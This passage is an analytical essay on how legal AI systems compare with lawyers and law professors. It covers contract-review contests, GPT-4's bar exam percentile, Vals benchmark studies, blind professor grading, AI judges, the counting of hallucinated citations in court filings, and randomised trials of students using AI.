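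The lawyers had four hours. According to Superlegal, a sister brand of LawGeex, they used a drop-down menu to mark each issue and had instructions to set aside what they knew and follow the definitions provided. This made the comparison consistent, but it also turned legal review into labelling, which the developers had trained the program to do.

#### How the scoring worked

Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018) explains the arithmetic behind the F-measures, which averaged 94 percent for the program and 85 percent for the lawyers. A lawyer who finds 24 of the 30 issues in a set of contracts but also raises 3 false alarms has found 80 percent of the issues, and about 89 percent of the 27 flags are correct. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of those two percentages, or about 84 percent.

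- Recall, the share of real issues that the lawyer found, is 24/30, or 80 percent.
- Precision, the share of the lawyer's flags that were right, is 24/27, or about 89 percent.
- The F-measure is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 84 percent.

The F-measure falls well below the ordinary average when precision and recall are far apart. A lawyer who flagged 300 passages to be sure of catching all 30 issues would have perfect recall and 10 percent precision. The ordinary average of those is 55 percent, but the F-measure is 18 percent.

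The F-measure also gives missed issues and false alarms equal weight, though clients may not. A reviewer who found 27 of the 30 issues and raised 7 false alarms would also score 84 percent. A client who feared signing something harmful would probably prefer that reviewer to the first one, since a missed clause could lead to a lawsuit, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check.

#### The results and a critic

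Feldman reports that the top-scoring lawyer tied with the program at 94 percent, while Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* says that two lawyers reached 95. Either way, the program was about as good as the best lawyers and much more consistent than the rest. One lawyer found only 55 percent of the issues in one agreement. However, the program's average is based on only five documents, so a score of 70 on a sixth would have lowered it from 94 to 90.

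The difference in speed is less doubtful. The lawyers took 51 to 156 minutes, with an average of 92, and the program took 26 seconds. The program's time doesn't include anyone checking its work.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the study, thought it might understate the benefit of the software, because the lawyers gave the task their full attention, whereas at work they might have rushed it while waiting for a plane. Her point is fair for careless mistakes, but lawyers at work would also know what their client wanted from the deal, and the test gave them no way to use that knowledge.

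Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, argued in Adams Drafting's *Automated Review of Contracts* that the 30 issues were too broad to be of much use. One was whether an agreement contained a clause against poaching the other company's staff. A lawyer who finds such a clause still has to work out whether it forbids hiring those people or only approaching them. Adams also pointed out that these agreements raise the same issues again and again, so success with them may not extend to less standard contracts. He now works for a competing company. If the company's description of the definitions and menu is right, he was wrong to suggest that the lawyers had only their experience to go on.

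### What the organisers claimed, and what they were selling

The Supreme Court researchers cautioned that, although their model won, another term or another group of experts might well have produced a different result. Pauline Kim, one of the four researchers, said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program* that there is much more to law than whether a court affirms or reverses. Lawyers also need to know what rule the court will lay down, which the model did not try to forecast.

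In the announcement that Artificial Lawyer published, CaseCrunch said that machines could compete with lawyers, and sometimes beat them, on a precisely defined question, but cautioned that its win did not prove software better than lawyers at forecasting in general. It also claimed that systems like its own could solve legal bottlenecks "permanently and reliably", which one contest on one type of complaint could not establish.

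LawGeex was less cautious in its 2018 press release, *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals*. The headline is about contracts in general, but the result came from five agreements of one type.

CaseCrunch and LawGeex both had software to sell, and both brought in outsiders to make their contests more credible. A Cambridge law lecturer and a director of the analytics company Premonition judged CaseCrunch's contest, and an independent consultant marked LawGeex's. Outside judges can catch cheating and scoring errors, but they have less influence over the choice of task, which the company can make to suit its program. They also can't do much about selective publication. A company that loses a private trial has good reason to keep quiet, so the public mostly hears about the wins. The seller's program would therefore usually win the contests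 that get published, however well it did on other tasks, even if the reported scores are accurate.

The Supreme Court study is more trustworthy in this respect because the researchers had no product to promote and committed to forecasting a whole term before they knew what the cases would show. Vals, an outside testing company, has since compared legal AI products from several vendors on the same tasks.

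None of the three contests tested lawyers working with the software, although many people expected lawyers to use it that way. Justin Brown, a lawyer and chess player who took part in the LawGeex study, told LawGeex that a person and a computer together would do better than either alone. Superlegal still cites the study as proof that AI is better than lawyers at routine contract review, but it also tells customers that legal professionals check its reviews.

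## Language models against lawyers in exams and blind grading

CaseCrunch's program could only predict rulings on complaints, and LawGeex's could only look for known issues in contracts. A general-purpose language model can attempt a written answer to almost any legal question, so researchers could test it on the exams lawyers take and the work clients send them.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take for a licence to practise, with a score in the top 10 percent. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share. Half of its 400 points are for 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half are for six essays and two longer exercises based on supplied documents. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, enough to pass in every state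 that uses the exam.

Outside collaborators ran the test, including Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, who had worked on the 2016 Supreme Court forecasting model, and Casetext, a company that launched an AI legal assistant the same month.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of the percentile. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. A footnote in an early draft of the collaborators' paper said that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. The claim fits a chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

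February is a bad month for this comparison, because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score on the state's February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's rank against other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and exercises |
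|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two rows, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, estimated its centre and spread from official data, and calculated the share of people who would score below GPT-4. Leaving out people who failed lowers GPT-4's rank a lot. Suppose 100 people take the exam for the first time, 62 score below GPT-4, and 30 fail. Those 62 include all 30 who failed, so GPT-4 beats only 32 of the 70 who passed, or 46 percent.

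The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam rejected this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez says the fairest comparison is with first-time test-takers, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. That seems right, since few readers of "top 10 percent" would have assumed a comparison group full of people who had failed in July. The score itself is less disputed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result, though he questioned how the researchers had graded the essays.

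#### What an exam measures in a machine

Even with the right comparison group, a bar exam score means something different for a machine than for a person. The exam covers a small part of what lawyers do, but licensing authorities can rely on it because a person who passes has nearly always spent years in law school, and someone who can learn and apply that much law can usually learn the rest of the job. As with chess, the score is evidence of wider ability because of how people achieve it. Martínez argues that because GPT-4 had absorbed an enormous amount of text in training, it in effect took a closed-book exam as an open-book one.

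Reliance on stored rules matters little to someone who only wants correct answers, because a machine can use those rules at work too. It matters more to someone who takes the score as evidence of general legal skill. GPT-4's results show why. Compared with people who passed, it scored at the 69th percentile on multiple choice but at the 15th on writing. People's results on the two halves tend to go together, so a total of 298 is a better guide to a human candidate's writing than to GPT-4's.

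Some legal work is also hard to compare through exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) used blind graders to compare AI and human answers in Indian law exams, but left legal drafting out of its scores because its layout rules are so strict. The one draft graded in a pilot had so many formal defects that it was "not evaluable".

### What a fair comparison needs

Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 studies with human baselines and published a checklist in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They recommend that researchers specify which group of people they are comparing a model with, and recruit enough members of that group to represent it. They also recommend giving people and models the same questions, with comparable instructions, tools and effort, and scoring both in the same way. Finally, they ask researchers to report how uncertain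 the result is and to describe the conditions fully enough for others to judge them.

Comparable effort is the hardest of these to arrange. A model can read a 900-page document in minutes and never gets bored. A test of who would do a job better under normal conditions should have people work in their usual way, to their usual deadlines. If the test is meant to show what people are capable of, they need more time and a good reason to try hard, like the prize money that Pim Niemeijer and Shin Jin-seo played for.

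Graders also shouldn't know who wrote what. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) asked lawyers and law students to rate legal documents labelled as written by a person or an AI. They rated the documents labelled as human work higher for correctness. They also generally preferred a long version to a short one, but this preference reversed when the long version was labelled AI and the short one human. A comparison without blinding would therefore be biased against the machine, and one that didn't control for length could favour whoever wrote more.

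### Seven legal tasks, February 2025

The testing company Vals AI published two comparisons between lawyers and commercial legal products in 2025. For the first, the *Vals Legal AI Report*, eight law firms contributed more than 500 samples of the work they do, along with ideal answers. Cognia Law, a legal services company, recruited independent lawyers of average ability. The lawyers received the assignments as if from an ordinary client, had two weeks to complete them, and didn't know they were taking part in a study.

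| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Answering questions about court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Extracting passages and data | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Redlining | 79.7% | 65.0% or 59.4% (Harvey Assistant) |
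| Searching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

The right-hand column makes AI look slightly better than it should, because it compares average lawyers with the best of up to four products, chosen after the results were known. Two of the four products did worse than the lawyers at extracting data.

Redlining means marking up a contract with proposed changes, or reviewing changes that the other side has marked. In one question, someone had added a single clause on page 11 of a licence agreement. The lawyers found it easily and explained its effect. Harvey Assistant mentioned it along with many changes that nobody had made, and Vincent AI, the only other product tested on redlining, couldn't tell the new text from the old. But Vals tested the products' general assistants rather than their dedicated redlining features, because those features didn't suit many of the questions.

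Vals gives two scores for Harvey's redlining, 65.0 percent in its table and 59.4 percent in its text. The lower figure fits Vals's method better, because the score is the share of 69 checks that the answers passed. Passing 41 checks gives 59.4 percent, but no whole number of checks gives 65.0. The lawyers outscored Harvey by at least 14 points by either score.

The lawyers' win on company filings is weaker evidence. These questions required several rounds of searching in EDGAR, the US government's database of company reports, and only one product, from the startup Vecflow, remained in the comparison after Harvey withdrew.

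Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that, according to Vals, AI did better on easy cases and worse on complex ones that required reasoning. The hardest extraction question, which asked for 40 items from three credit agreements, fits that pattern less well. CoCounsel got 61.7 percent of the items, the lawyers got 39.2 percent, and the other three products got between 11.7 and 40 percent.

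#### Points for completeness

Vals had a language model do the scoring, because a person would have needed more than 400 hours. The model checked whether each response included each fact in the ideal answer. This method favours thorough answers. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, the lawyers correctly said yes, but they lost credit for not adding that in some circumstances the other side had time to fix the problem. Every AI product's answer included this detail.

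A client would probably want to know about that period, so the lost credit was fair. But Vals also found that longer responses generally scored higher, and an answer graded against a list of required facts earns points for what it includes without necessarily losing any for padding. LawGeex's F-measure at least counted false alarms against a reviewer.

### Two hundred research questions, October 2025

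Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, published in October, used human graders instead. Law firms contributed 200 questions about US law, one of which Vals discarded because of an error. Three products made for lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and OpenAI's ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. The four scored between 74 and 78 percent, and lawyers scored 69 percent.

Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40, and clarity and presentation for 10. Graders gave up to three points for accuracy (a), three for sources (s) and two for presentation (p), so an answer's score was

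50 × a/3 + 40 × s/3 + 10 × p/2

An answer with flawless law, patchy citations and good presentation gets 50 + 13.3 + 10, or about 73. One that reaches the right conclusion with minor legal errors, has perfect citations and needs some tidying gets 33.3 + 40 + 5, or about 78. The lawyers' score of 69 therefore doesn't mean that they got 69 percent of the questions right, and a product can gain on them through citations alone. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products, at 80 percent, but scored about 6 points lower for its sources.

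The grading was better arranged than February's. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it, using the law firms' reference answers for comparison. A third checked every score of zero.

The human baseline was narrower because one US law firm supplied all the lawyers. Two hundred questions measure those lawyers' performance fairly well, but adding more wouldn't show whether another firm's lawyers would do better. The participating lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that didn't involve generative AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* notes that they seem to have had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back weak answers.

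Neither side could ask follow-up questions. One question was whether California law lets someone cancel a deal, or claim triple damages, "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers realised that this was about selling securities and scored 100 percent. The AI products scored between 3 and 80 percent, and some answered about real estate. At work, a lawyer or chatbot that was unsure could ask. The test instead favoured whoever could guess what another lawyer meant, which is presumably one reason the lawyers led on four of the ten types of question.

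The lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. Some of the products' zeros came from technical failures or missing sources. A client who mainly fears a useless answer might therefore prefer the lawyers despite their lower average.

#### Vendors who withdrew

Vals let companies withdraw their products before publication, and in February it named those that did. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* says vendors could withdraw after seeing their results, on the condition that the withdrawal became public. LexisNexis, one of the largest legal publishers, withdrew from every task except legal research, which Vals postponed to the October study. The October report doesn't include LexisNexis, and says the vendors who had originally signed up for legal research chose not to take part. But according to Artificial Lawyer, at least one major vendor took part and then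 kept its results private.

As with the earlier contests, publication was selective, so the range of 74 to 78 percent probably overstates how well legal products do in general, even if the scores of the four remaining products are correct.

#### Margins that don't add up

Vals also reports that AI beat the lawyers on 150 questions, or 75 percent, by an average of 31 points. Where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9. If the lawyers led on all the other questions, AI's average lead should be

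0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points

Any ties would make it larger. Yet the lead in overall scores was only 5 to 9 points. A 31-point margin on three quarters of the questions would be consistent with that only if the lawyers led by 57 to 73 points on the rest.

Vals doesn't explain the discrepancy. The margins may compare the lawyers with whichever product did best on each question. The best answers would then average about 90 percent, which is plausible if the products failed on different questions. This would also explain why the lawyers' leads were so small, since they would have had to beat all four products at once. If so, the 31-point margin applies to someone who can always pick the best of the four answers, and the lead of 5 to 9 points is the better guide for anyone who uses one product.

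### The professors' study

Vals graded answers against a key, but Nyarko and colleagues wanted to test questions that may not have one. They invited all sixty professors who had recently taught contracts from a particular casebook, and sixteen took part, from fourteen law schools. The sixteen are listed as co-authors, and three of them (Ian Ayres, Gregory Klass and Rebecca Stone) wrote the casebook. Professors from the 14 highest-ranked law schools made up 38 percent of the participants, compared with 22 percent of those invited, so the baseline was probably strong.

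Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind that students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Ten were about particular cases or statutes, ten about legal doctrines, ten about hypothetical situations and ten about policy. In one hypothetical, a seller offers a valuable poster for $20 but says that the buyer can accept only by having the words "Contracts Are Cool" written in the sky over the city. The buyer sends a telegram instead, and the question is whether there is a contract. One policy question was why courts disfavour punitive damages for breach of contract.

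Each professor then answered ten questions written by others. They were to spend no more than three minutes on each and do no research, as they would with a student waiting. The professors marked 14 of their 153 answers as involving research or a subject they didn't teach, and leaving these out hardly changed the results.

Two Google systems, the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM with access to the casebook, answered the same questions. Finally, the professors compared pairs of answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They had to choose even if the two seemed equally good. They made 2,918 choices.

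Gemini won 75.9 percent of its comparisons with professors, and NotebookLM won 74.8 percent. The best professor won 51 percent of comparisons with the two systems, and the worst won 3 percent. Every judge preferred the systems' answers more often than not, though one did so only 56 percent of the time. The systems' lead was about the same on all four types of question, so it didn't come only from recalling cases.

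Judges also flagged 3.5 percent of the systems' answers and 12 percent of the professors' as likely to harm a student's learning. Rates for individual professors ranged from 1 percent to nearly 40, and those with the lowest rates did better than either system.

#### How the ranking works

Win rates can mislead when contestants don't all meet the same opponents equally often. Nyarko and colleagues therefore also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each contestant a strength, ξ, so that

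chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, and a win rate of 75 percent corresponds to an Elo lead of about 190. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, then under the model A should beat C nine times in ten, even if they never meet. Ranking the professors required a model like this because the study never paired two professors' answers. Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, though Gemini's lead over that professor could easily be due to chance.

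NotebookLM won only about 40 percent of its comparisons with Gemini, even though it had the casebook. Nyarko and colleagues suggest that Gemini already had enough knowledge of first-year contract law, and that supplying a whole book may have made the relevant passages harder to find.

#### Length and style

Even with word limits, length was the strongest predictor of which answer won, which is some evidence that the systems won by writing more. The researchers told both systems to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and at most 155. They took this range from sample answers that the professors had submitted with their questions, under instructions that suggested imagining a long line of students and an important faculty meeting to get to. The limits kept the systems from writing essays, but they didn't match each answer to the length of its opponent.

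Nyarko and colleagues then estimated how often the systems would have won if judges had responded only to length, readability, tone and other surface features. The systems won more often than that, so content probably mattered too. In a Stanford Law School interview, *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Nyarko says that the AI answers were often more complete and covered exceptions, while the professors got straight to the point. The lawyers in both Vals studies lost points for doing the same. The three-minute limit is realistic for office hours, but it leaves a professor little time to add exceptions. These results don't show what the professors could have written with an hour and access to a library.

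Answers that included more questions and other teaching prompts tended to lose. *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* argues that a teacher might ask a follow-up question to find out what a student has misunderstood, or deliberately hold back a clear answer. A comparison of single replies gives no credit for either.

#### Is the preferred answer the correct one?

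The judges were experts told to consider legal accuracy, so they would probably have rejected an answer that got the main rule wrong. The professors had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, and the systems won about as often on those as on the others. This suggests that most of the preferred answers were right, at least on the main point.

But nobody checked the answers one by one, and in trials the judges took only about 45 seconds per choice. That is just enough time to read two 90-word answers at an ordinary 240 words per minute, with no time to look anything up. The judges saw the pairs for each question together, so they could get to know the topic, but they could still have missed a plausible mistake about a minor exception.

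Nyarko, a law professor who teaches contracts, describes being fooled by an AI-written document. A Claude model drafted a company charter for a venture investment that looked fine to Nyarko, but a colleague who specialises in venture financing called it "total trash". The model did much better once the researchers gave it a standard template and a structured procedure. The professors in the study were judging questions from their own course, so they were much less likely to be fooled this way.

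Nyarko and colleagues argue that the judges were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed with one another more than the win rates required. That benchmark is the lowest agreement arithmetically possible, so it is easy to exceed. Two judges who each picked Gemini's answer at random 76 percent of the time would agree in 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64 percent, of cases. The real judges agreed in about 65 percent of cases on hypotheticals and doctrine, 68 percent on cases and statutes, and 77 percent on policy. Only the policy figure is clearly above 64 percent. Better evidence for a shared standard is that each judge was more likely to choose a professor's answer over the AI's when other judges liked that answer.

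As the researchers say, these results don't measure whether students learn more from the AI's answers. The results also may not extend to other subjects. Nyarko mentions an earlier study by Lisa Ouellette and others in which AI tutors did less well in intellectual property law, though that study was designed differently.

### Newer models and AI judges

The professors graded the answers in August 2025. To compare newer models without asking the professors again, Nyarko and colleagues used another language model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge. They first tested it on 754 pairs of answers that the professors had judged, and it agreed with the majority of the other professors about as often as the most typical professor did.

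Llama then judged 42,652 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the professors came last. Nyarko told Stanford Law School that the gap between AI and people grows as the models improve, but Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The check on Llama was easier to pass than it sounds, because the professors preferred the AI answer so often that a judge who always chose it would match the majority on most of the pairs that included a professor's answer. Studies from other countries also give reasons to distrust AI judges of AI answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), an OpenAI model and an official Polish committee both marked AI answers to a legal exam. They roughly agreed about style, but the model's overall marks were always higher, and it missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the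 committee found. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German law, found that one AI judge could stand in for a human reviewer on answers written by people but not on answers written by AI.

Human judges also found that professors lost on average to Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, so that result doesn't depend on Llama, but the claim that the gap has since widened does.

Legal experts don't always agree with each other. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners scored the same 15 answers to the Thai bar exam, and their agreement was only 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Three leading language models agreed with each other more, at 0.77. This doesn't necessarily make them more reliable, because they had converged on the view that two of the three examiners shared. None of the 26 models tested reproduced the third examiner's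 scores on the disputed answers.

Boston has a similar worry about teaching, because some of the best classes happen when a professor rejects the consensus. Nyarko and colleagues chose their AI judge for its agreement with the majority. Researchers who do this are unlikely to notice if the judge marks down a good answer that most professors would not have given.

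## What happens when legal AI is used in practice

In the blind comparisons, lawyers and professors answered questions they were given. In legal practice, someone first has to decide which question to ask, and a court or client may act on the answer.

### Counting invented citations

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show what the law is, so citing an invented case misrepresents the law. A language model that writes without looking up cases can produce a plausible case name, court and date for a case that never existed, an error known as a hallucination.

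The most widely quoted count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, says that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. He counts false quotations and misdescribed cases as well as fictional ones.

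Vals AI's report on legal research put the total at over 370 in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 by the end of December. By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334.

Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee found the same in a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes suspected cases. He attributes 64 percent of the entries to people without lawyers and 18 percent to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that they came overwhelmingly from solo practices and small firms. Judges and arbitrators have made the same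 mistake. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

The number of new cases seems to have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models. But some of it may not be real, because Charlotin often finds decisions months late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, yet the database had only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

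The errors have also become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. Anyone with a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists, but they have to read the case to check whether it supports the argument.

### Why the count gives no error rate

The number of decisions in the database depends on three things:

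decisions = A × e × d

The number of court decisions about invented material in AI-assisted filings is A × e × d, where A is the number of filings people prepared with AI, e is the share of those that contain invented material, and d is the share of the bad filings that a court notices and writes about. If people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2 percent contain an invention, and courts catch half of those, there will be 100 decisions. If people file 100,000 the next year, the error rate halves, and courts still catch half, there will be 500 decisions, five times as many, even though the tools, or the people using them, have become twice as reliable.

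Nobody knows what share of filings in the world's courts is written with AI, and it is hard to measure even for one court. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) describes running an AI detector on complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from Santa Clara County in California. The detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing is full of stock phrases, which make it hard for a detector to tell AI text from human text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises another study of court filings for relying on a detector whose accuracy had not been tested on legal text, and adds that such tools disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers.

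The Stanford researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, which almost certainly involved AI, and on filings from before ChatGPT. They then estimated what share of new complaints resembled the first group more than the second. That share rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco. Both figures exclude debt collection cases.

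If use on this scale is typical, 2,334 decisions over more than three years suggest that courts write about only a tiny fraction of AI-assisted filings. That fits Charlotin's view that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". But the Stanford figure can't be used for the missing A, because it covers complaints, which mainly set out facts and seldom cite many cases, while invented citations usually appear in briefs. It also doesn't measure d, the share of bad filings that courts notice.

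### How often the tools make mistakes

Researchers can avoid the problem of the missing total by questioning the tools directly. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes the best-known such test, on research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the company behind Westlaw. Both companies had advertised their products as avoiding hallucinations. The products use retrieval, meaning they search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer.

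The researchers wrote more than 200 questions, many of them deliberately difficult. Some concerned recent changes in the law, and others contained a false assumption. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than 17 percent of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about twice as often. In the group's earlier study, general-purpose chatbots had hallucinated on 58 to 82 percent of legal questions.

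Few of these errors were invented cases. One product presented a rule on abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. Another accepted a questioner's false claim that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, and said her reasons concerned copyright. Retrieval can fail because the search misses the right document or finds one that is out of date or from the wrong state.

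These results describe products from the spring of 2024, and the test did not compare them with lawyers. In the Vals study of October 2025, newer legal products scored higher than lawyers, but none of them came from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Both companies' tools still appear in court decisions. Charlotin's database has two entries dated 28 April 2026, one for a lawyer who cited an invented case after using Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel and one for a lawyer who cited three after using LexisNexis's Protégé. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October decision about filings whose author admitted copying points from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Such cases are probably a minority, since reported incidents have largely come from consumer chatbots, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026).

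In a more recent study of ChatGPT, *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, so a more capable model doesn't always invent fewer citations. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so the study can't confirm or refute Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in 2026.

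Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, which other courts had cited a median of over 500 times. The median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. Less famous cases may suit an argument better, but they take longer to check.

### Garfield AI's win in court

Garfield AI is an English law firm that uses a language model to recover unpaid debts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales, approved it in 2025. The firm handles claims of up to £10,000, which are often too small to justify paying a solicitor. Its software drafts the letter demanding payment, the claim form and later documents, and the client approves each step. In announcing the approval, the regulator said that the software would not be able to propose case law, a high-risk task for language models, and that named solicitors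 would be responsible for the firm's work.

Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reported in June that Garfield had won a case, which news coverage presented as the first trial won by an AI law firm. Being first is less impressive than it sounds, because the regulator had approved Garfield only a year earlier and there were few such firms. English courts also don't let software address a judge, so a machine can't have argued the case alone.

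The win shows that a firm built around a language model can take a real dispute to a favourable judgment, but it is very weak evidence of how good the firm is. A firm that won only half its trials would have an even chance of winning its first, and a claimant with a signed contract and an unpaid invoice has a good chance whoever prepares the papers. A fair test would compare many similar claims, some prepared by the software and others by solicitors or the claimants themselves, including those that people lost or abandoned.

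Small debt claims are also among the most standardised disputes in law. The general-purpose model inside Garfield could attempt far more, but the firm restricts it to a fixed sequence of documents and excludes the task most likely to go wrong.

### Trials of people working with AI

Unlike the early contests, several randomised trials have tested people working with the software. The participants were law students. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or enthusiasm from those who don't.

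*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized controlled trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students completed realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students considerably faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did improve quality, the weakest students gained most.

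Schwarcz and another group repeated the experiment with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, and Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, including writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, and the researchers randomised which tool went with which task.

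This time both tools clearly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity, which combines quality and speed, on five of the six tasks. The significant gains ranged from 38 to 115 percent with Vincent and from 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview. (A student who produced equally good work in half the time would have gained 100 percent.) Students using o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but handed in more invented material than students working without AI, while those using Vincent handed in about the same amount as students without AI. Vincent's retrieval seems to have prevented most of the extra errors, at least on these tasks.

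The researchers said that AI could improve the work of human lawyers (LawNext, 2025), but their participants were students. Experienced lawyers might gain less, as the stronger students did with GPT-4, or they might gain more because they notice when the tool is wrong. Midwest Frontier AI describes a later trial with about 100 participants, who were also law students.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing debt cases. When someone sued over a debt never responds, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but it should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The assistant, which cited the relevant documents, reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62 percent and their time by up to 34 percent. The gains were largest on requirements that involved searching many documents.

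These trials measure a person and an AI tool working together. A student who recognises and discards a bad answer raises the AI group's score, so the results don't show how the tools would do alone. They are still better evidence of usefulness at work than an exam score, because few clients would want a tool to work unsupervised.

### Why good scores and bad filings coexist

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Tests usually report an average over many answers, but one invented case can ruin a whole brief. If each citation has a 1.23 percent chance of being invented, the best rate that Liu and colleagues measured, a brief with 20 citations has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one:

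1 − (1 − 0.0123)²⁰ = 0.22

At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 percent, the chance that a brief contains at least one invented citation is 74 percent. In practice, invented citations probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the share of affected briefs smaller. But a model that gets more than nine in ten citations right can still be unsafe to use without checking.

Errors also tend to have milder consequences on tests than in court. Under the formula Vals used for legal research, an answer with worthless sources would still earn 60 points out of 100 if its law and presentation were perfect. A judge who found the same sources in a brief might fine the lawyer. The opposing lawyer has a reason to look for weak points and, like the adversary that beat KataGo, needs to find only one.

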